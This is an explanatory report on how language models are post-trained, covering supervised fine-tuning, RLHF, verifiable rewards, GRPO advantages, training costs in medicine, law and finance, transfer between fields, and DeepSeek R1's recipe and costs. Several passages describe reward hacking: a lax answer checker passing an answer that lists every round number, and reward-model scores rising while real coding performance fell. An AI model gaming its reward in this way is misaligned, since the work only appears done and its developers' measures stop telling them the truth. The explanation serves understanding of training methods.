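# Post-training for specialised fields, and whether reasoning models are being improved faster and more cheaply

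## What is post-training, and what counts as one iteration of a model?

Post-training is all the training a language model goes through after its developer has made the base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. It turns the base model into a system that answers questions, follows instructions and works through problems. Developers train the model on example answers to imitate and on people's preferences between answers. They also have it attempt tasks and reinforce whatever scores well. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, says the term came from OpenAI and first gained wide notice when the company used it in 2023 to describe GPT-4. Performance in specialised fields, meaning paid expert work such as medicine, law, finance, engineering or laboratory science, depends heavily on post-training.

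### From predicting text to answering a question

Take a small tax problem. A self-employed designer took in 60,000 last year and had 15,000 of deductible costs. The tax is 20% of profit. How much does she owe? The answer is 9,000.

A base model's training text includes many sentences like these. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that came next. Xiaomi trained the base of one recent model on 27 trillion tokens, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Given the tax problem, a base model may produce the answer, or it may equally produce a second exercise about a plumber, because worksheets on the web tend to continue that way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and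 colleagues (2022) attribute this problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model to imitate good answers. Someone who knows the subject writes out an answer (subtract the costs, take 20% of 45,000, state the result), and training raises the probability of each token in it. The training calculation is the same as for the base model, but it is applied to different text. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that later work followed, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and assembled demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts.

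Writing answers is slow, and people can often judge an answer they would have struggled to write. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that judgement. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In RLHF the score comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will like. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs, and the reward model learned to assign each answer a score r. Its loss for one pair is −log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers' scores differ by 1, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a contractor prefers the higher-scoring one.

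The language model then answered about 31,000 further prompts without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model towards higher scores. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because an unconstrained model will over-optimise the score. Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

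Still, a reward model only estimates the opinions of the people who supplied the rankings. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and generally told them to skip items that required expertise they lacked. People who do not know that the tax falls on profit could easily prefer a fluent answer of 12,000, which is calculated on the designer's whole income.

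Nobody needs to vote on answers to the tax problem, because a program can check whether the answer is 9,000. A score that a program can compute reliably is called a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training project, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function. The check must be strict enough to prevent reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. If the program only searches the text for "9,000", for example, an answer that lists every round number up to 20,000 will pass. Much professional work also has no single right answer. A letter advising the designer on whether to form a company can succeed or fail in many ways, so a developer may have another model score it against a rubric, which is a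 list of separate criteria, often written by experts.

### One step of reinforcement learning

An RL run repeats a short cycle thousands of times. Each cycle starts with a task, which consists of a prompt and a grader, the program or model that scores the result. The model works inside an environment, the software that determines which actions it can take. The tax problem hardly needs an environment, since the model only has to write. A more realistic version might give the model a copy of a spreadsheet program and a folder of receipts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at laboratories and at firms that build such environments, found that people in the industry use these terms loosely and that sellers often supply the task and environment together.

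The model now makes several separate attempts, called rollouts, at the same task. It picks tokens partly at random, so the rollouts differ. Some subtract the costs first, while others tax the full 60,000. The grader gives a score of 1 to each rollout that ends in 9,000 and 0 to the rest.

Next comes the update, which has to turn those scores into instructions about what to encourage. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, introduced the most widely copied way of doing this in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), under the name group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It compares each rollout with the others in its group by computing an advantage:

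A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the score of one rollout, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Suppose that two of eight attempts succeed. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The two positive values and the six negative ones cancel exactly. Other counts of successes change the weights a good deal:

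| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none occurred | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none occurred |

A lone success on a hard task thus counts for much more than one success among many on an easy task.

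In the basic form of GRPO, every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the two successful rollouts and lowers it for the tokens in the six failed ones. This is crude, because a rollout that reached 9,000 through two errors that cancelled out gets +1.73 on every token, including the errors. The algorithm also limits how far a single update can push any token's probability, and it keeps the penalty for drift.

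*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and RL with one formula. Both methods adjust the probability of each token in a text, with the adjustment scaled by a coefficient. In SFT the text comes from a collection of examples and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO the model has just written the text, and the coefficient depends on the text's score and can be negative. GRPO also costs less than PPO, which needs an extra network to estimate the expected score, typically one about as large as the model being trained. GRPO uses the group's mean score instead.

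The top and bottom rows of the table matter most for difficult fields. When all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The denominator is zero too, so implementations add a tiny constant to keep the division defined, as in the formula in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). Every advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. The same happens when all eight attempts succeed. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on large-scale RL, reports that the number of prompts with perfect scores keeps growing during a run, so fewer and fewer prompts in each batch contribute to training. To correct this, it samples more prompts than the batch needs and discards those the model always or never solves.

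Larger groups help on hard tasks. If the model solves a task 2% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight will contain no success, compared with about 27% of groups of 64. Several of the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks with at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Below that rate, RL has almost no successful attempts to reinforce. SFT avoids this problem because it can train on one good answer from any source, which is one reason developers commonly run it first.

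### How the recipes changed

InstructGPT went through SFT, reward modelling and RL once each, in that order, and the whole procedure used little computation. Ouyang and colleagues report that SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day) and RL took 60, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3, the base model. SFT and RL together used less than 2% of the base model's training computation.

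Over the next two years developers mostly added rounds. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 went through six cycles of sampling answers, filtering them and retraining. Tulu 3 used around a million examples and a million preference pairs, then finished with only a short RLVR stage on roughly 10,000 prompts.

RL became the main part of post-training with DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek-AI first applied RL directly to a base model, with no example answers, and called the result R1-Zero. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its writing was poor and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. DeepSeek-AI therefore trained R1 in four stages: SFT on a few thousand readable examples,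 a large RL stage, another round of SFT on selected outputs, and a final RL stage that combined verifiable rewards with reward models.

In 2026 several laboratories divided post-training among specialist models. For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi started from one shared SFT model, trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and search, and merged them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or word probabilities of another. Lambert and Timbers include among the motives the growing cost of RL and the tendency of mathematics, code and tool use to trade off against each other in a single run. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra follow the same plan with more than ten specialists each. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 stays closer to the R1 sequence. This history relies on laboratories that publish their methods, and Lambert notes that the makers of the most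 complex models have not released full details of their training.

### Checkpoint, post-training run, base model

"Iteration", the cycle from an existing model to an improved one, can refer to three quite different amounts of work.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights from some point in a training job. Saving one adds almost nothing to the cost of the job. During the R1-Zero run, DeepSeek replaced its reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, which makes 26 successive versions of one model over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek also named three checkpoints between the stages of R1's training: Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

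A new post-training run starts from an existing base model and uses different data, tasks or methods. R1-Zero and R1 are two such runs, both on DeepSeek-V3-Base. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a newsletter essay from the time of Claude 3.7, compares this to Formula 1, where a team builds a chassis and engine once a year and then finds most of its speed through changes during the season. The essay quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who attributed most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 to post-training. It also reports that the average score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, rose from 35 to 48 in its second version, while its developers left most of the pretraining unchanged.

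Many developers now add a phase called mid-training, in which they train the nearly finished base model on data with a higher share of code, mathematics or worked reasoning. Interconnects counts this phase as post-training, while Xiaomi lists it under pre-training. A model that differs from its predecessor only from mid-training onwards may therefore count as having the same base or a new one, depending on the definition used.

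A new base model means repeating pretraining with a new architecture or a new body of text. How often a developer needs one depends on whether post-training mainly draws out abilities already latent in the base or teaches new skills, and this is still unsettled. Interconnects argues that it mainly draws out latent abilities. If so, there should be a limit to how far post-training can improve each base, and progress must eventually wait for the next one. The essay concedes that post-training can teach new skills, and says it is hard to tell whether a given skill was absent beforehand.

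A post-training run is no longer always the cheap option. In an estimate that Lambert reproduces, the research firm SemiAnalysis puts post-training and RL at 55% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computation in the last quarter of 2026, and pretraining at 7%.

The apparent pace of DeepSeek's releases depends on what counts as one iteration. Lambert and Timbers list V3 in December 2024, R1 in January 2025, V3.1 in August, V3.2 in December and V4 in April 2026. These five releases over 16 months have an average release interval, the time between two public releases, of four months. Lambert and Timbers leave out an update called V3-0324 because it kept the same recipe; including it lowers the average to 3.2 months. Counting only whole version numbers gives a single step, from V3 to V4, in 16 months. V3 and R1 appeared a month apart, but they share a base model, so that interval doesn't show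 how fast DeepSeek can make a new one. Pooling companies shortens the interval further. If three firms each release a model twice a year and all the releases are evenly spaced, a new model appears every two months, even though no firm has sped up.

The 2026 recipes that merge specialist models also make iterations harder to count. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *MOPD* that each specialist trains independently, so a failure or a change of settings in one does not affect the others. A developer could retrain the coding specialist alone, merge again and release the result. That would be a new post-training run, but it should cost less than a complete one because most of its parts are reused. If an analyst counts each run as one iteration, the cost per iteration will appear to fall even if an hour of training costs the same as before.

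## Why was post-training a bottleneck in specialised fields?

In medicine, law, finance and science, developers struggled to get good answers for a model to imitate and reliable scores for its attempts. Experts' labels are expensive, many good answers can't be checked against an answer key, feedback can take hours or months, and the most useful records are often private.

### Four causes

Labelling specialised data takes someone who knows the field, because the ordinary reading of a text is often wrong. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a headline announcing that a company will cut 10,000 jobs. Most people would call that bad news, but investors may welcome it. Bloomberg, the financial data company that built the BloombergGPT model, used in-house financial experts, consultants or both as annotators, depending on the difficulty of the task. Two people labelled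 each example, and a third settled disagreements.

Expert comparisons are expensive. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a developer wants doctors to compare 10,000 pairs of answers, that each comparison takes 20 minutes, and that a doctor charges $150 an hour. At $50 per comparison, the set would cost $500,000 and take about 3,300 hours. Under Bloomberg's procedure, second and third readings would bring the total to $1,135,000 if two doctors disagreed on 27% of the pairs, roughly the rate among InstructGPT's contractors. Part of this spending recurs when the model changes, because a reward model trained on comparisons of the old model's answers becomes less reliable as the new model's answers move away from them. Replacing 30% of the original comparisons would cost another $150,000.

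Even an expert with unlimited time can't always supply an answer key. Two competent lawyers may give a client opposite advice on whether to settle a case, both with good reasons. Short factual answers can also be hard to grade. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, reports that among older ways of grading free text, human graders were expensive, and programs that counted shared words failed on synonyms and abbreviations. If the reference answer was "heart attack" and the model wrote "MI", it could score nothing.

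Slow feedback holds up RL training because a run needs scores before it can make its next update. A cell culture may take days to show a result, a treatment weeks and a lawsuit months. If each of R1-Zero's 10,400 steps had involved a one-hour wait for scores, the run would have spent 433 days waiting. With a one-day wait, it would have spent 28 years. A developer can instead ask an expert to predict the outcome. Bloomberg's annotators, for example, marked whether a news story was likely to raise or lower long-term investor confidence. This produces a label immediately, but the developer again has to pay for expert labour.

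Finally, outsiders often can't see the records that experts work from. Bloomberg's analysts had collected financial documents for forty years. Some were for sale and others were available only through Bloomberg's own products, and the company could not release the collection. In medicine, Warner and colleagues point out that MedHELM, another large suite of tests, relies mostly on proprietary data, so other researchers can't reproduce its results. Public records such as company filings may be hard to use as well. Filings are usually long PDFs full of tables, and Wu and colleagues think existing training sets left them out for that reason. Of the types of financial text they tested, filings showed the widest gap between their model's predictions and those of general models.

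### When nearly every attempt fails

A model learns nothing from RL on a group of attempts that all fail, and these causes also make such groups expensive to avoid. A model new to a field may fail nearly all the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to groups of 64 attempts and adds the cost of having the doctor from the invented example grade them at $50 each.

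| Success rate | Average attempts per success | Chance of a success in 64 attempts | Grading cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 99.9% | $500 |
| 2% | 50 | 73% | $2,500 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 27% | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6% | $50,000 |

If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, 64 attempts give a 73% chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 0.1%, a developer would need about 1,300 attempts for the same chance. Grading that many attempts may be affordable with a cheap automatic grader, but it plainly isn't if a doctor has to grade them.

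Grading errors also matter more when successes are rare. If a grader passes 1% of wrong answers, it lets through about one wrong answer for every two right ones when the model's success rate is 2%, and ten for every right one when the rate is 0.1%. Under GRPO, a lone success in a group of 64 gets an advantage of +7.9, so a wrong answer that is the only one to pass pushes the model hard towards the mistake. Fields without answer keys have the least reliable graders, which makes it difficult to train models on their hardest tasks. SFT on worked answers can help, but experts have to write those too.

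### Training on a field's own text

Text is easier to collect than labels, and an earlier approach was to train a model on large amounts of a field's own writing. BloombergGPT is the best-known example from finance. Its builders combined 363 billion tokens of financial text with 345 billion tokens of general text and trained a 50-billion-parameter base model from scratch. Training lasted about 53 days and stopped after 569 billion tokens, when the model was no longer improving on held-out text. Only 5 billion of the financial tokens came from Bloomberg's own articles and analyses, while 298 billion came from the web.

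Wu and colleagues compared the model with three contemporary open general-purpose models, one of them more than three times its size. It came first on four of five public financial tasks. On Bloomberg's internal sentiment tests, it averaged 62, against 36 for the best of the others.

That lead over general models lasted only months. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-4 on the same five tasks in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* and also listed the scores of small models trained on labelled examples for each task.

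| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news sentences | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a named target | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in loan and credit agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Questions on earnings reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT in four of the five comparisons, and its users did not have to pay for any special preparation for finance. The comparison is loose, because Li and colleagues copied BloombergGPT's scores from its own paper and the test samples may differ. They suggest that GPT-4 won because it was larger. Labelled data was still valuable, as the small models in the last column comfortably beat both large ones on headlines and names.

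A cheaper approach is to continue training an existing model on a field's text. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, did this with eight Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters and a German medical corpus of 9.5 billion tokens. They tested 18 checkpoints of each model on multiple-choice questions and used another model to choose between free-text answers. Preference scores made 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while multiple-choice accuracy took 3.5 billion. That difference rests on only six models and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Scores for clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, but factual accuracy kept rising to the end. On HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, only two of the eight models finished above their starting points.

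Continued training can also weaken a model's existing abilities. Baichuan, a Chinese company that makes medical models, reports in *Baichuan-M1* (2025) that it struggled to improve a well-trained model's medical ability without the model losing some of its general ability.

More recent medical models still tend to beat the general models they are based on. Warner and colleagues found that Google's MedGemma 27B had a mean win rate of 0.50 against other models on questions with checkable answers, compared with 0.46 for the general Gemma 3 27B. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports relative gains of about 17% and 20% for two other medical models. However, the model with the highest average score in that survey was Qwen3-8B, which had no medical tuning. General models from the large laboratories also took the top places in *Medmarks*. Developers have often gained more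 by waiting for a better general model than by specialising an old one.

Specialised training is still necessary, because "general" models now include a good deal of it. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), an opinion essay, quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the progress on benchmarks to "billions of dollars spent paying PhDs, MDs, and other experts" to write questions and example answers. If he is right, the large laboratories paid for specialist data once and spread the cost across all their users.

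### Does reinforcement learning in one field help in another?

The bottleneck would matter much less if a model could learn to reason on mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and then apply the skill to law or medicine. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Breaking Barriers* with 16 benchmarks. Four covered mathematics, seven covered coding, and five formed a "knowledge-intensive" group: two in medicine, one in law, one in finance and one on checking statements against tables.

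Their observational study compared 18 publicly available RL-trained models with the models their RL had started from. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points on benchmarks from the fields used in training and fell by an average of 3.2 points on the rest. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on knowledge-intensive benchmarks.

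These averages are fragile. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the fields they had trained on. Two coding models from one project, Absolute Zero Reasoner, gained 30 and 25 points in their training field, and without them the average gain in the training field disappears. The smaller of the two passed 0.5% of a set of basic Python problems before RL and 77% afterwards. The jump is so large that the starting model probably rarely gave answers in a form the grader could read. The results for Fino1-8B, a model trained on finance, are also hard to interpret. Its score fell from 61% to 29% on the legal benchmark, but it also fell from 32% to 28% on the financial benchmark, so there was no gain in finance to carry over to law.

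Developers had trained these 18 models in many different ways, so Hu and colleagues also ran an interventional study. They trained three copies of a small reasoning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, using identical GRPO settings. Each copy was trained on 40,000 problems of a single kind, either mathematics, code, or questions from other subjects. The table gives some of the results, in per cent.

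| Benchmark | Before RL | After mathematics | After code | After other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| MBPP (code) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

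Training on mathematics improved results in code, and training on other subjects improved results in mathematics, but none of the three runs produced a statistically significant overall gain outside its own field. Results in law hardly changed, and results in finance got worse after every run. The run on other subjects lowered accuracy on the knowledge-intensive group as a whole, although its average score on its own training questions rose by 71%.

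Hu and colleagues attribute this to differences in the form of reasoning between fields. They had a model label each step of worked solutions by type, such as planning, setting up, calculating or checking, then measured how far the mix of steps differed between fields, with zero meaning no difference. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge-intensive group, and 0.69 between code and the knowledge-intensive group. The five knowledge-intensive benchmarks also differed more among themselves than the mathematics or coding ones did. This explanation fits the results, but missing knowledge would explain them equally well, because practising algebra doesn't teach a model which drugs interact. The third run used questions from many subjects, so it can't show what 40,000 medical questions would do for medicine.

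Other studies found wider transfer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 5,000 prompts each. RL on mathematics, scored by a checking program, raised the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 58.5% to 82.9%. RL on ordinary chat requests, scored by a reward model without access to correct answers, raised MATH-500 from 71.6% to 79.2%, close to the 79.8% reached with RL on mathematics. Most of this gain on MATH-500 came from fewer reasoning errors, which fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%. Format errors had been only 1.8% to begin with.

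Science benefited less from this training. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, mathematics training with the checking program left the score at 43.4%, and the same method on questions from many subjects lowered it to 38.9%. RL on chat raised it to 49.0%, though two smaller reward models did not produce this gain. Open-ended writing also needed its own training. On one test of conversation, the model trained on chat won 61% of comparisons, while the model trained on mathematics won 30%. General-Reasoner, an earlier model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts, also won only 30%. Yin and colleagues did not test medicine, law or finance.

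*When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar order. Training on any of four fields raised the same Qwen base model's MATH-500 score by about 20 points. Science improved partly through training on other fields, while logic and puzzles improved mainly through training on their own data. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that RL on a single problem combining several disciplines could beat training on a full mathematics dataset in subjects outside mathematics. One problem can't teach a model much chemistry or biology, so the gain must come largely from abilities it already had. Transfer can also start from a specialised field. In *MedCalc-R1* (2026), RL on medical calculations improved results on school mathematics and GPQA.

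The starting model probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Yin and colleagues began with a base model that had not yet learned to reason at length, and nearly any RL brought that ability out. Hu and colleagues began with a model that had already learned it from R1, so less remained to gain. An additional run supports this explanation. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was not a reasoning model, on mathematics, accuracy outside mathematics rose by a statistically significant 1.4 points. If this is right, the general benefit of reasoning training comes early and mostly once, and later gains depend more on the field. Their mathematics run on the small reasoning model also supports this explanation, since the gap between gains inside and outside mathematics grew from 2.1 points after 100 steps to 6.2 after 1,200.

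### How much training each field needs of its own

Finance-specific training is least necessary for tasks that involve calculating from documents. GPT-4's general reasoning helped it perform much better than BloombergGPT on earnings reports. But for extracting names and classifying headlines, a modest set of expert labels helped more than the size of either model.

In medicine, general models already lead on questions with a fixed answer, and specialised training adds most on open-ended ones. Baichuan's M3, for example, roughly tied with the general Qwen model it was built on when questions had a fixed answer (win rates of 0.598 and 0.603), but led on open-ended questions (0.568 to 0.516). Warner and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared M3's predecessor, M2, with a newer general model.

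The case for relying on transfer from training in other fields is weakest in law. Three kinds of RL changed the LegalBench score by at most half a point, and legal advice has no answer key to train on directly. A legal model therefore needs lawyers' judgements in some form, or a base model with much more legal knowledge.

Science falls in between, because models get somewhat better at exam questions with training elsewhere, but laboratory work depends on local practice. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. The essay argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that building a separate training pipeline for every such task would cost more than it saved. It accepts that developers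 can sensibly train a model once on tools everyone shares, such as web browsers. Training on one laboratory's slides is harder to justify because only that laboratory would benefit.

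## How did automatic checking make reasoning training cheaper?

Automatic checking made reasoning training cheaper by replacing human scorers with programs. If a task has an answer key or a set of tests, a program can score millions of attempts without a doctor or lawyer reading any of them. This removes two of the obstacles described above, costly labels and slow feedback, but only for such tasks.

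### What a checking program replaces

*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, notes that verifiable rewards remove the need for the human comparisons and reward model used in RLHF. An answer key also stays valid as the language model changes. The designer in the tax example owes 9,000 whichever version of the model answers, so a developer can reuse the problem in every later run.

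The saving grows with the number of attempts, and R1-Zero made about 5.3 million. If doctors had graded them at the invented price of $50 each, grading would have cost $266 million. DeepSeek puts the GPU time for the whole run at $202,000, or just under four cents per attempt, including generating the answers and updating the model. In practice, without a checker, DeepSeek would probably have trained a reward model on far fewer human judgements and accepted its errors, rather than hiring doctors to grade every attempt.

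A checker can also replace some of the people who write example answers. In rejection sampling, a model attempts each problem several times, and the developer uses the attempts that pass for SFT. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples for R1 this way. The supplement to the peer-reviewed version in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), puts the cost of creating the SFT data at 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, which is less than two cents per reasoning example.

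Someone still has to build the automatic checks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual ones: algebra software and proof assistants for mathematics, tests for code, database lookups for facts, and the final result for games. For code, DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming-contest problems whose test cases were not public, and had an older model write programs to generate new test cases. It then used known correct solutions to remove invalid tests, and kept the tests that caught known wrong solutions.

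Developers also still need GPUs to generate every attempt. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on open training software, lists the work that surrounds the training step in RLVR: generating rollouts, verifying them, coordinating the machines, and repeatedly copying the updated weights to the system that generates the next rollouts. Some checks are also slow. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the lack of large-scale RL on software engineering, where R1 improved little on V3, to long evaluation times.

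### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1

R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on the final result. In mathematics, the model had to put its answer in a box, where a program compared it with the reference answer. In coding, the model's code had to pass test cases. The format reward was for placing the reasoning between a pair of markers, and neither reward scored the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen language models exploit them in large training runs and retraining them would have taken more computation.

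DeepSeek's supplement lists 26,000 RL prompts in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. The science questions were all multiple-choice, with four to eight options. This is a much looser check than checking a boxed numerical answer, because a blind guess would earn the accuracy reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

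R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The biggest gains were on hard problems. Accuracy on the most difficult of the MATH benchmark's five levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easier levels soon levelled off.

The model improved partly by writing longer answers. Their length grew throughout the run, and the count of words such as "wait" and "mistake" rose five- to sevenfold. Accuracy and length both jumped at around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens. Longer answers require more computation, both during training and whenever someone uses the model.

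R1 itself went through the four stages described earlier. DeepSeek began with SFT on readable examples mainly to improve the product, since users preferred reasoning they could follow. To make these examples, people rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a model produced more in the same style, and people checked the results. The table shows scores for R1-Zero and for R1 after each stage.

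| Test | R1-Zero | First SFT | Reasoning RL | Second SFT | Final RL (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), % | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), % | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions), % | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
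| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat), win rate in % | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

After the first SFT stage, R1 scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, and the later stages raised its score to only slightly above R1-Zero's. On science questions, it still scored lower than R1-Zero after the final stage. R1 did become better than R1-Zero at programming contests, following instructions and chat.

Chat tasks had no answer key, so DeepSeek scored them with learned reward models. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final RL stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. In one example in the supplement, the reward model's score kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. By contrast, R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with a program checking its answers.

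### What the $294,000 covers

DeepSeek puts the cost of R1 at $294,000, assuming an Nvidia H800 chip rents for $2 per hour. This covers 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating SFT data and 41,000 for R1.

The largest omission from R1's $294,000 is the cost of training its base model, V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining and 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle. At $2 per hour, that comes to $5.57 million, about 19 times the figure for R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* likewise lists roughly $6 million for the base model in addition to the $294,000. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimated about 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3 from the size of the model and its training data, so the reported hours are plausible. But it priced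 them at only $2.9 million. At that rate, R1's hours would have cost about $170,000, so the dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed hourly price of a GPU.

Other omissions are harder to quantify. DeepSeek's cost table leaves out its first trials, which used a model with 30 billion parameters and older A100 chips. It also omits salaries, the cost of having people rewrite and check the reasoning, and failed approaches, although the supplement has a section on unsuccessful attempts. V3's training text also included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add them deliberately, but accepts that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. If so, R1 benefited a little from OpenAI's spending.

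R1's post-training took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 29 times the 5,000 used for V3's. However, V3 also learned from earlier models in the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours may not include their training. Automatic checking lowered the cost of scoring an answer so much that it became worthwhile to score millions of them. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* attributes R1's improvement over V3 to this RL rather than to any change in architecture.

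### How the recipe has changed since

The range of checkable tasks has widened. OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, ended its post-training with RLVR, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes runs on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. This stage raised the smallest model's average score across ten tests from 40.6 to 42.7. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes OLMo 2's successor, which also has checkers for general domains, including questions from many subjects and prompts that require the model to follow instructions precisely.

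Olmo 3 also changed how it turns scores into model updates. Like DAPO, it discards groups in which every attempt gets the same score. It no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to tasks that are very hard or very easy for the model. With that step, a single success in eight attempts counts 2.65 times as much as a success on a task the model solves half the time, compared with 1.75 times without it.

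*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the model's reasoning scores, which DeepSeek calls comparable to GPT-5's, to a larger computing budget, and its better tool use to a pipeline that generates training tasks in bulk. The paper also acknowledges that V3.2 typically needs more tokens than Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to match its quality, so the long answers that helped R1-Zero had become a weakness.

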